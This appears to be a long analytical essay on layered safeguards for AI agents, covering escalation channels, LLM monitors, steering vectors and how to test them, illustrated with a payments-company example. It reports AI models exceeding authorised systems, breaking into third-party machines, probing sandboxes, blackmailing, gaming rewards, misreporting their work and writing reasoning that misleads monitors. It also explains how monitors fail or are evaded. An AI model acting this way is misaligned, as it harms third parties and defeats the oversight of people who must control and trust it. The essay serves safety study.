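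Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the test doesn't show whether they would have held back in a real one. Telling an agent that its work is real may not convince it, because testers can say the same thing in a simulation.

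### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

An agent that deliberately hides its aims has no reason to use an escalation channel, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Pistillo and colleagues warn that models may try to keep their operators from discovering leaks, sabotage and theft. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in the four incidents, but the incidents still show how an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor.

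Anthropic replayed the transcripts through a monitor designed to detect sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. When researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. The research model's actions alone looked innocent, and the monitor raised an alarm only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A company could run one judge that reads the agent's reasoning and another that does not, so that each might catch what the other misses. Both judges would still have the weaknesses common to language models.

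### Exits that do not work

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort it. The abort command failed because Anthropic's evaluation software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine. This is a clear example of an unanswered channel, where the agent's willingness to abort did not prevent the break-in.

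The internal research model had also lost its target before it attacked anyone else, so Anthropic tested whether a working way to quit the task would have helped. It replayed the episode with instructions that let the model quit with a specific command, without penalty, if the environment had failed and the model gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns every time when the replay began at its discovery that the target was down. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of cases when the replay began later, while it was debating whether its surroundings were real.

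This is closer to real agent work than the blackmail scenario, and it suggests that steering works much better before an agent has settled on a plan. The exit is easier to provide than an escalation channel because nobody has to respond to it, but it achieves less because the supplier still isn't paid.

Reminders can become less effective within a few steps. Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before the next action, but in only 55% with one turn in between and 40% with three. The runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a warning at the top of the system prompt would have been far back in the context. The payments company would do better to show its compliance notice on the payment form each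 time the agent opens it.

### Stronger agents and smaller budgets

A harmful option can become more attractive to a more capable agent because the agent is better at carrying it out. In the earlier worked example, blackmail had a 0.6 chance of success, and the escalation channel reduced blackmail to 21% of runs. If a stronger agent raises that chance to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the score for blackmail rises from 25 to 45 while escalation stays at 38, so the agent chooses blackmail in 66% of runs. The company would have to make the channel more effective to keep its old level of protection.

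Monitoring faces a similar problem. Dung and Mai point out that nobody has shown that AI feedback works when the model giving it is much weaker than the model being trained. The same doubt applies to a cheap LLM judge that watches a much stronger agent. Hugging Face showed that containment can also fail when an agent finds a gap its developer did not know about.

More capable models do not always behave worse. In another of Anthropic's simulations, the task was impossible without probing or breaking the sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that the differences come mainly from how much training rewarded cheating, though it has not confirmed this. If so, better training can offset some of the risk from more capable models.

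A single decision to save money or improve performance can weaken several layers. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what is given up for safety, including money and performance. Anthropic does not use its classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the activity being tested. At the payments company, a manager who wants invoices paid faster could raise the cap, have the judge check only a sample of payments and give the deputy director other work. Each change might look reasonable by itself, but together they would weaken all three layers at the same time and for the same reason, and no layer would show a fault.

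### How one layer can weaken another

The conditions above all come from outside the safeguards, but one layer can also weaken another. In a simple case from the 2026 tests, classifiers were left off because the isolated environment was trusted.

Activation steering can weaken a model's trained refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested six models and reports that steering one of them, Qwen 14B, towards "self-awareness" increased its compliance with harmful requests from 4% to 42%. Adding simple jailbreaks raised compliance to 80%. Steering a model's output format can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) tested vectors that made models more compliant in general and vectors that made them answer in JSON, a standard data format. Both kinds reduced refusals of harmful requests in every model tested, although the JSON vectors had a smaller effect.

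The likely mechanism is geometric. Refusal depends partly on one direction in the model's activations, and a steering vector built for another purpose may point partly against it. If *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, developers can subtract the overlapping part from the steering vector *s*:

*s*′ = *s* − (*s* · *r*)*r*

This consistently reduced the damage in the six models, but *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that it does not restore safety completely, so some of the harm must have another source. Steering can also strengthen refusals, as *AlphaSteer* (2025) aims to do, but then it is difficult to keep the model useful for harmless requests. A developer who adds a "calm" vector to prevent blackmail should therefore test the agent's refusals again with the vector on.

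Escalation channels can weaken monitoring by filling the inbox that also receives the monitor's alarms. In an example with invented numbers, a payments agent meets 10,000 difficult cases a year and attempts fraud in 100 of them. The LLM judge catches 90 of these attempts and raises 99 false alarms. The reviewer has time for 500 messages, so she reads all 189 alarms, and only the 10 frauds the judge missed get through.

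The company then adds an escalation channel, and attempts fall to 10. The judge catches nine of them and raises 100 false alarms, but the agent also sends the reviewer 3,000 escalations. If she reads 500 of the 3,109 messages at random, she will see one or two of the nine true alarms. If payments go ahead unless she objects, eight or nine frauds will get through. The channel has prevented 90 attempts but barely reduced the number of successful frauds. A separate queue for alarms would have reduced that number to one.

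In practice, there can be far more transcripts than people can read. When Anthropic widened its search for incidents to about 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude did the second review. Using a model reduces the work for human reviewers, but the model may make the same mistakes as the agents it checks.

Developers can weaken a monitor by training the agent on its verdicts. Training then rewards the agent as much for disguising a forgery as for not committing one. Suppose an agent attempts 100 forgeries in practice cases and the monitor flags 90. Training on those verdicts stops 72 of the 90 but teaches the agent to disguise the other 18. The monitor now flags nothing, so the company sees a perfect record. Attempts have fallen from 100 to 28, but all 28 get through, compared with 10 before.

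Dung and Mai similarly worry that representation engineering, combined with training, could teach a model to deceive more effectively. There are signs that models adapt what they disclose to their audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers when Anthropic asked about it in the middle of the incident, and in 27% when it was told that the operators would not read its reply. Anthropic does not consider the difference large and has not traced it to training.

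The evidence that training can make a model more willing to break rules is stronger. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, which means collecting the reward for a task without doing it as intended. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. By contrast, adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the kind of biased reasoning seen in Mythos 5. To tell whether an agent has improved or has only learned to pass its monitor's checks, a developer needs at least one monitor that was not used in training.

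## Arguments for and against relying on a single control

In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) describes becoming suspicious because they had heard only praise for defence in depth. The case for it rests on four premises: no known control is reliable enough alone, nobody can verify that a control is as reliable as it needs to be, other controls fail in partly different cases, and the harm they prevent outweighs the burden of adding them. If one of these premises is false for a particular agent, its deployer may do better to put all their effort into one strong control.

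### No known control is reliable enough alone

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that no "magic insight" will make AI safe, just as none made computers secure. He wants models in high-stakes uses to follow their specifications with as many "nines" of reliability as the use requires (99.9% is three nines), and he admits that nobody knows how to do this yet. Commercial aviation has reached about seven nines, with roughly one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut the death rate per kilometre about a hundredfold. The best steering measure in Wiser Human's tests reached only two nines, though the test scenario was designed to provoke blackmail.

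*Towards Hodge-podge Alignment*, a post by Cleo Nardo, explores the idea that the only workable strategy is to combine many half-finished methods. In one example, an AI runs on an isolated server with a narrow text channel, chooses at random from its top 1% of actions and is penalised for large effects on the world, while a person inspects a simplified version of its neural networks. A commenter thought the idea was probably wrong, because a simple method such as teaching an AI human values might work, but supported the research as a hedge. That seems right, because a company choosing safeguards now can't use a simple solution that may not exist.

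Another critic objected that combining methods is the wrong way to start, since engineers don't build a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. The critic added that the Swiss cheese model assumes a system that works until something disturbs it, but preventing every accident would not make an AI with the wrong aims benign. A defender of the proposal replied that giving an AI good aims and limiting the damage from bad ones are separate tasks, and that layers help with the second. The objection is weak for the payments agent, which pays most invoices correctly and only occasionally does something harmful, but much stronger for an agent that persistently pursues a goal its owner does not share.

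### Nobody can verify a control to the level that matters

A control might be good enough without anyone being able to show that it is. OscarD gives the example of software that experts have checked thoroughly and believe to be secure, but that still contains an unknown flaw.

The chance of a mistake in a safety argument limits how low a failure rate the argument can establish. Suppose a developer gives a seemingly sound argument that a control fails in one case in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake and the control would then fail in 10% of cases. The failure rate to plan for is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the claimed rate. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion changes this rate very little, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible mistake. A second layer that stops 90% of the failures,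 whatever their cause, reduces the rate to one in ten thousand.

Supporters of a single control can correctly answer that the argument for the second layer's 90% figure might also be wrong. But that figure is a much more modest claim. If the second layer stops only half of the failures, it still halves the risk, whereas a mistake about the first layer means that it fails a hundred thousand times as often as claimed.

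### Other controls fail in partly different cases

One commenter on Nardo's post thought that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases and for roughly the same reasons. If so, combining twenty of them achieves little more than using the best one. Dung and Mai's comparison supports this view for the cheap training methods, which have nearly the same weaknesses.

The reply was that a well-constructed combination should have every safety guarantee that its parts have, so it will work if any one of them works. But this only makes the combination as good as its best member, which is no reason to add the others. The argument also depends heavily on the combination being well constructed, because parts can interfere with one another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Llama-2, six safeguards together let through slightly more harmful requests than the best one did alone.

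The overlap between two controls varied widely even among the pairs that Yang tested, so it can't be worked out from a general argument. A deployer therefore has to justify the particular layers it uses rather than rely on a general case for layering.

### Another layer costs less than the harm it prevents

Most safeguards bring diminishing returns. As OscarD points out, a country's thousandth nuclear warhead adds much less deterrence than its tenth, so money often achieves more in a neglected layer than in one that is already strong. Building several layers can also draw on a wider range of people and resources. For instance, a microbiologist and a software engineer could both help to prevent pandemics, but probably not by working on the same safeguard.

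Adding methods costs money, and Nardo suspects that it also makes an AI safer but less competent. Nardo notes that it is already easy to build an AI that is safe and useless.

Suppose that ten improper payments a year get past the payments company's existing layers, with an average loss of 5,000 euros each. A new layer that stops half of them saves 25,000 euros. If the layer costs 15,000 euros a year, including the time staff spend on false alarms, it is worth having. Another layer with the same cost that stops half of the remaining five saves only 12,500 euros and is not worth having. An escalation channel takes little effort to describe in a prompt, but it requires the deputy finance director's time.

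This calculation compares a new layer with doing nothing, but the company could also spend the 15,000 euros on improving a layer it already has. OscarD suggests that the many protections used early in the Covid pandemic, such as masks, distancing and contact tracing, may have been less cost-effective than faster testing and approval of vaccines.

### The case for one strong control

In a comment on OscarD's post, Chris Leong wrote that you can't stop a tank by placing six children in front of it and calling them defence in depth. If every layer is weak enough, a capable adversary can defeat all of them with little more effort than it needs to defeat one. For example, a state's hackers who know of a flaw that nobody else has found can get past any number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs.

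Multiplying the layers' failure rates is misleading because it assumes that the agent doesn't search for gaps. Suppose two independent layers each block 90% of the possible ways to make an improper payment, leaving 1% open. An agent that tries one way at random succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that makes 100 random attempts succeeds 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that can work out beforehand which ways are open succeeds almost every time. A third such layer would leave 0.1% open. An agent making random attempts would then need 1,000 of them for the same 63% chance, which may take a fast agent very little time.

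A single control may also be easier to check. OscarD would much rather have one strong, fairly simple argument that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is aligned than many vaguer ones. Three independent arguments, each 90% likely to be sound, would give a 99.9% chance that at least one is sound. But if the only doubt about all three is a shared assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance is just 90%, the same as for one argument. OscarD concedes that strong arguments of this kind are hard to find and may contain unnoticed mistakes.

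Extra layers also create more ways for safeguards to interfere with each other. Three layers form three pairs, and ten form 45. Physical safety devices can cause the same trouble. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* describes a near-meltdown at the Fermi reactor, where an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

Finally, minor safeguards can take effort away from the main problem. OscarD worries that aligning a superintelligence seems so hard that most researchers will not really try, and will build many less important layers instead. The payments company could make a similar mistake. Adding an escalation address to the prompt is much easier than rebuilding the payment system to check who issued each approval, but only the rebuild removes the flaw that makes forgery possible.

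Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic view of safeguards against a much more capable AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, engineers who fail to land a spacecraft can pay for another attempt, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a failure to control superintelligence could kill everyone. Engineers usually learn how failures in several layers combine by studying accidents, so such a failure would remove one of the main ways in which layered systems improve.

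Lawfare responds that the book's case depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The third matters most for layered defences, because failures by weaker systems could show developers which safeguards need work. The lack of a second chance doesn't favour a single control either, because that control would also have to work the first time.

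### Delay, early warning and secrecy

A layer that cannot stop an adversary may still slow it down or reveal it. Barak cites Butler Lampson's remark that a house's alarm, not its lock, protects it from burglars. An attacker needs to succeed only once against a model that simply refuses harmful requests, but has to avoid detection every time if the developer also looks for suspicious requests.

An alarm changes the earlier example considerably. Suppose again that 1% of the ways to make an improper payment are open and the agent keeps trying ways at random. Each failed attempt now has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, and staff shut the agent down when they receive one. If *q* is the share of ways that are open and *d* is the chance of an alarm after a failed attempt, the agent's chance of succeeding before it triggers an alarm is:

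*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 9%

Without an alarm, an agent that kept trying would eventually succeed. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of raising an alarm, the agent would succeed only 2% of the time. The 2% figure holds only if someone acts on the alarm at once and the agent can learn only by trying. An agent that found the unblocked route by reading the company's documents would make no failed attempts, so it would raise no alarm.

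Supporters of layers reply that an agent usually doesn't know exactly which safeguards it faces and can't easily find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit the time or computing power it can use to defeat the others. The agent's ignorance may not last, because developers publish descriptions of their methods and copies of an agent can share what they learn, as OpenAI's models did on their internal message board.

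Secrecy doesn't help steering, because an agent has to know about an escalation channel to use it. The channel can still provide delay, because an agent waiting for the deputy's answer has a reason not to forge an approval yet. It can also provide early warning, because the agent's message alerts the company to conflicting instructions, although a hostile agent is unlikely to send that message.

Some safeguards might hold even if an agent knew everything about them. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* hypothesises that certain limits would bind even a vastly more intelligent attacker. It also argues that an AI could not count on persuading people to help it and would risk detection by trying, and that developers could make persuasion harder by requiring several people to authorise an action. The payments company could, for example, require two directors to sign any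 large payment with separate keys. Nobody can test the hypothesis on a superintelligence yet, but the two-signature rule would also be useful against today's agents.

### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that more guards could reduce security in three ways, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

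An extra component can introduce a common-mode error, a new way for everything to fail at once. Farnam Street reproduces Sagan's example of an aircraft with several engines. Each extra engine can keep the aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures disable all the other engines. Suppose that each engine has a small chance *p* of failing on a flight, and that the aircraft can fly on one engine. The chance of an accident is then *p* with one engine and about 0.4*np* with *n* engines, where *n* is at least two, because separate failures of all the engines on one flight are very rare. An aircraft with two engines is therefore safer than one with a single engine (0.8*p*), but an aircraft with three is more dangerous (1.2*p*). Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

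An escalation channel can have the same flaw if its answers override the other safeguards. Suppose the payments agent attempts 100 improper payments a year, and the LLM judge and the bank's cap together let through 1% of them, so one succeeds. The company adds a channel that cuts the attempts to ten, but any payment the deputy approves through it skips both the judge and the cap. The agent sends her 300 messages a year, and in 1% of them a misleading account leads her to approve an improper payment. Three improper payments a year then succeed through the channel and an average of 0.1 outside it, so the total rises from one to 3.1. If her approvals still had to pass the judge and the cap, and these were as effective as before, the total would be 0.13.

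People may take less care when they know that others are checking the same thing, an effect called social shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed the craft, but apparently none noticed that its switches were upside down.

Suppose one reviewer misses 10% of improper payments. Two equally careful reviewers who failed independently would together miss 1%. But if each becomes less careful because of the other and misses more than about 32% (the square root of 0.1), the pair will miss more than one careful reviewer would. *Redundancy and Reliability* derives a similar result from a mathematical model, in which free-riding can make a more redundant system less reliable even with an unlimited budget.

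At the payments company, the person who reads the judge's alarms might become less careful because she expects the agent to report its own problems. The agent might also leave a suspicious invoice for someone else to notice if its prompt says that the deputy reviews doubtful cases. This is speculation, but a model could respond this way without being lazy in the human sense.

Backups can lead people to overcompensate, taking greater risks because they feel safer. Sagan interprets the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 this way, though others blame pressure to launch or NASA's organisational culture. A joint in the shuttle's booster had two rubber seals so that the second would hold if the first leaked, but the cold made both less resilient. Managers at the company that made the booster initially supported delaying the launch because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA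 official reminded them of the second seal.

The payments company might likewise raise the agent's daily limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros because it now has an escalation channel. If the channel prevents 90% of improper payments, but each remaining one is ten times as large, the expected loss is the same as before. The company could also lose more than before if the channel stops working.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a security force that keeps hiring guards when security seems too low. Only common-mode error, in the form of infiltrators among the guards, was enough on its own to make the policy backfire. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation led managers to take on more risky sites as they hired more guards, which left the system vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan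 recommends increasing supervision capacity along with the number of guards. A company that deploys more agents would similarly need more people to answer their escalations.

The simulation relies on assumed numbers rather than data. For instance, it assumes that shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55%, so hiring enough guards will always make up for it. Other researchers thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy, or doubted that extra guards were true redundancy, because one guard may not be able to do the whole job. The second point also applies to steering. A monitor and a channel cannot replace each other, because a monitor cannot resolve a conflict between the agent's instructions and a channel cannot block a payment.

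Norman's fourth problem is that the most dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their work, by propping open locked doors and writing down long passwords. OpenAI's token-splitting model did something similar when a scanner blocked it. This is a strong reason to add steering to a system that already has strict controls, because an agent with a legitimate way to finish its task has less need to get round them.

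### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to carry out complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on the internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to users. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model also tried to use external tools when doing so could be unsafe.

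Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI did not release the model even though it already had other safeguards, including new monitoring software that was supposed to flag unusual behaviour by agents within 15 minutes. In effect, OpenAI held the model's own behaviour to a minimum standard instead of relying on other layers to make up for its faults.

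Such a standard makes sense because several layers depend on the same behaviour. An escalation channel works only if the agent asks before acting and describes the problem accurately, and a monitor that reads the agent's reports works only if those reports are true. Suppose a new model attempts unauthorised actions four times as often as the old one. If the monitor's miss rate stays the same, four times as many get through. If the model's misleading reports also double the miss rate, eight times as many do.

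The decision also shows that a strict standard can hold back improvements. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it work through obstacles. An escalation channel could ease this conflict by giving the agent an alternative to giving up or exceeding its scope, but only if the agent uses it.

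OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution. It had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. The case therefore does not prove that OpenAI applies the same standard to every release. But Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, so OpenAI responded to the weak layer by trying to repair it.

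### Steering alone, or monitoring without steering

Neither argument supports steering as the only control. With no other layer, nothing would stop the harmful acts that steering fails to prevent. Steering is also a poor choice as a single strong control, because a hostile agent can ignore a steering control such as an escalation channel. A payment system that checks who issued each approval would be a better candidate, but it would also have to add up the payments to each supplier to stop an agent from splitting an invoice into eight small payments.

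If an agent only drafts payments for a clerk to send, the clerk is a second layer of control, even though steering alone might seem sufficient for an agent that can do so little damage. The company should make sure that she actually reads the drafts.

Dropping steering because a monitor exists is easier to defend. If the company has only one part-time reviewer, she may prevent more harm by reviewing alarms than by reviewing escalations. Effective steering can also hide a badly trained model. In the earlier example, steering cut the monitor's true alarms from 3,483 to about 77. The company would probably replace the model if it saw the higher number, but might trust it with more money if it saw only the lower one. It can avoid this mistake by also testing the agent in a simulation with steering turned off.

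Even so, having a monitor is not enough reason to drop steering. In the same example, steering greatly reduced the number of harmful acts that got through, even on pessimistic assumptions about the monitor. To justify dropping steering, the company would need evidence that it mainly prevents attempts the monitor would have caught anyway, that it creates new harms, or that the same effort would achieve more elsewhere. If the problem is reviewers' time, the company can drop the escalation channel and keep the clear written instructions, which don't need reviewers.

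### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the disagreement is about how capable the agent is compared with its defenders. Barak argues that an adversary's relative power matters more than its absolute power. North Korea with its present weapons might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today other countries can contain it. By this reasoning, layers could work even against superintelligent agents as long as the defenders' AI systems are stronger overall. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies most directly when one AI is far more capable than everything that might stop it. Barak agrees that humanity would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy us.

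The sides also disagree about whether to treat the agent as an adversary. Layers protect well against an agent that occasionally takes a bad shortcut, but much less well against one that searches them for gaps. An agent can do this without being hostile. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, and they searched for a way out of their test environment as persistently as an attacker would. A deployer should therefore ask how hard an agent will search for a way round an obstacle, as well as whether it wants to cause harm. Steering helps most with agents that would accept a legitimate alternative, including some very persistent ones.

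The remaining disagreement is over whether resources are fixed. In a comment on OscarD's post, zeshen wrote that safety engineers add a second barrier because even a very good one can fail, and that they do not treat defence in depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one. OscarD replied that limited resources force a choice between a few strong layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

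Whether one layer or two is better depends on how quickly returns on spending diminish and how much the layers overlap. Suppose spending *x* units of money on a layer gives it a miss rate of 1/(1 + *x*). With 18 units, the company can build one layer that misses 5.3% of improper payments or two that each miss 10%. If the two fail independently, together they miss only 1%. If the second misses 49% of what gets past the first, as Claude Haiku did when Yang paired it with Claude Opus, together they miss 4.9%, hardly better than the single layer. If the second misses more than 53% of what gets past the first, the single layer is better.

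Splitting a very small budget across layers can also be a mistake. OscarD suggests that someone with only one researcher may do best to assign them to a single layer. Likewise, if the deputy finance director has only half an hour a day, dividing it between alarms and escalations could leave both queues unread.

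## How to test whether a steering control adds protection

The payments company can test whether an escalation channel is worth the deputy director's time by running its agent in a simulated office under four conditions: with neither the channel nor the LLM judge that monitors payments, with only the channel, with only the judge, and with both. The company assigns cases to conditions at random and keeps everything else the same, including the model version and the other safeguards.

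### What to record

The test needs conflict cases, such as the supplier's threat to stop deliveries that night, to measure how often the agent attempts something harmful. It also needs ordinary invoices, to measure how much the safeguards interfere with the agent's work when nothing is wrong.

In each conflict case, the company records whether the agent attempted any harmful act and whether the judge stopped it. It should count every kind of harm, because an agent that no longer forges approvals might send the supplier a forged bank confirmation instead. The company has to measure the judge's miss rate on attempts made with the channel in place, since these may be harder to catch than the ones the channel prevents. The judge also has to run live, because an agent may try again after a block, and a judge that only reads saved transcripts would never be tested on the second attempt.

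On ordinary invoices, the company records false alarms, needless escalations and the share of invoices the agent pays correctly. An agent could avoid all harm by escalating every invoice, but then it would pay none of them. Yang points out that a false alarm from any layer is a false alarm for the whole system. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary invoices and the agent needlessly escalates 2%, up to 3% of them will wait for a person.

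Someone also has to decide which actions were harmful, and a second LLM judge is a poor choice. If it misses the same harmful actions as the monitor, they will be recorded as harmless, and the monitor will look better than it is. In a simulation, the company can instead check each payment against a list of the director's actual approvals. Less clear-cut cases need human labels. For one of Yang's three sets of actions, a person relabelled 224 cases without seeing the original labels, and the final set leaves out the 31 on which the labels differed. Leaving these out makes the labels more trustworthy but probably removes some of the hard cases that several safeguards would miss.

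### How to read the results

The table shows six possible results with invented numbers. Each figure is the number of harmful acts that get through in 10,000 conflict cases.

| Neither | Channel only | Judge only | Both | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | The channel prevents 90% of harm, with or without the judge |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 | The channel helps, but the judge misses half of what remains |
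| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 | The channel prevents only attempts that the judge would have caught |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 150 | The channel makes the whole system worse |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | The channel has no effect on this agent |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The cases are too easy to show anything |

A company that already has a judge should compare "judge only" with "both". Comparing "neither" with "channel only" can be very misleading. In the third row, the channel halves the harm on its own but doesn't reduce it further when added to the judge.

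The judge's miss rate on the attempts that remain with steering is "both" divided by "channel only", and its miss rate without steering is "judge only" divided by "neither". In the second row, these rates are 50% and 10%. In the fourth row, the channel must have done more than prevent attempts. It may have led the agent to commit new harmful acts or to disguise its attempts better, and reading the transcripts should show which.

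The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, since recent Claude models never blackmail anyone in the original scenario. The company would then need harder cases, or a model that misbehaves more often. Developers can make such a model, as Anthropic did by deliberately mistraining a version of Opus 4.8, but its attempts may differ from those of the agent the company plans to use.

### How many runs the test needs

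Joint failures are rare when both safeguards usually work, so the test needs many runs. Suppose the agent attempts harm in 0.85% of runs with the channel in place, as in Wiser Human's experiment, and the judge misses 10% of those attempts. Both safeguards then fail in 0.85% × 10% = 0.085% of runs. To expect ten joint failures, the company needs 10 / 0.085%, or about 11,800 runs.

Ten failures give only a rough estimate. If the company observes ten, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 18 failures, or 0.04% to 0.16% of runs. The same runs would contain about 100 harmful attempts. If the judge misses 10 of them, the interval for its miss rate is about 5% to 18%. That is narrow enough to rule out the 49% overlap that Yang found between two judges, but too wide to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 15% one.

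Without the channel, the agent would attempt harm in 38.7% of runs, so the company could expect the judge to miss ten attempts in about 260 runs. Most of the budget should therefore go to the conditions with the channel. Testing a weaker control requires splitting the runs more evenly between conditions. If "judge only" lets harm through in 1% of runs and "both" in 0.5%, the company needs about 4,700 runs in each of these two conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

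Repeating one scenario thousands of times doesn't help much, because an agent that behaves well in it once will probably do so again. If the company repeats each of *k* scenarios *m* times, and results from the same scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, the test is equivalent to about *km*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent runs. With *ρ* = 0.05, repeating 118 scenarios 100 times each is equivalent to about 2,000 independent runs. Repeating 1,180 scenarios ten times each takes the same total number of runs but is equivalent to about 8,100 independent runs.

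### What zero failures means

A test with no joint failures does not show that the joint failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 95% confidence, 11,800 runs without a failure show only that the rate is below about 0.025%, or one in 3,900. To show that it is below one in a million, the company would need three million runs without a failure.

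One of Yang's sets contained 129 harmful actions, and every judge caught all those that the rule layer missed. Zero joint misses in 129 cases puts the joint miss rate of the rule layer and any one judge below about 2.3%. The rule layer missed 6.2% of the set, so if a judge missed 10% independently of the rule layer, the joint miss rate would be about 0.6%. The result is therefore compatible with independence, but also with a joint miss rate nearly four times as high.

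### When an escalation counts as protection

If the agent writes to the deputy and then waits, the run counts as a prevented attempt because no harmful act has taken place. If the agent writes and pays anyway, the message protects the company only if someone reads it, has the authority to stop the payment and acts before the money is gone. Yang's results changed considerably depending on whether escalations counted as catches, so the company should decide before the test to score each escalation by what happened to the payment.

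Suppose the agent escalates 100 improper payments but goes ahead with them unless someone objects. The deputy reads 90% of the messages, gets to 80% of those in time, and makes the right decision on 95% of those. She then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%, of the payments, so counting all 100 escalations as catches would leave out the roughly 32 payments that still go through.

OpenAI's rules for its own research show how to handle an alarm that nobody can resolve quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The activity can therefore continue for about an hour before staff pause it.

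OpenAI did better than this in September 2026, when a model in training reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes a "Control Room" that can halt further model output within 35 seconds once staff order a stop. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research project doesn't need its own off switch.

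An answer after eighteen minutes may be soon enough for a break-in that takes hours, but not for a payment that takes seconds. The payments company therefore has to hold a doubtful payment until someone answers.

People also have to keep answering the agent's messages. An agent without memory may use a channel in every run even if nobody reads its messages, so a short test can make an unstaffed channel look effective. The company should run some cases as a series in which the agent remembers whether its earlier messages got a reply.

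### How much a reviewer can read

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices a day, and the deputy can spend two hours a day on its messages. At four minutes each, she can read 30. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of invoices, she gets ten false alarms, which leaves time for 20 escalations, or 2% of invoices. The company can use 2% as the test's upper limit for needless escalations, although genuine conflicts will also take up some of the 20. If the agent handles 150 ordinary invoices without a needless escalation, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the needless rate is below 2%.

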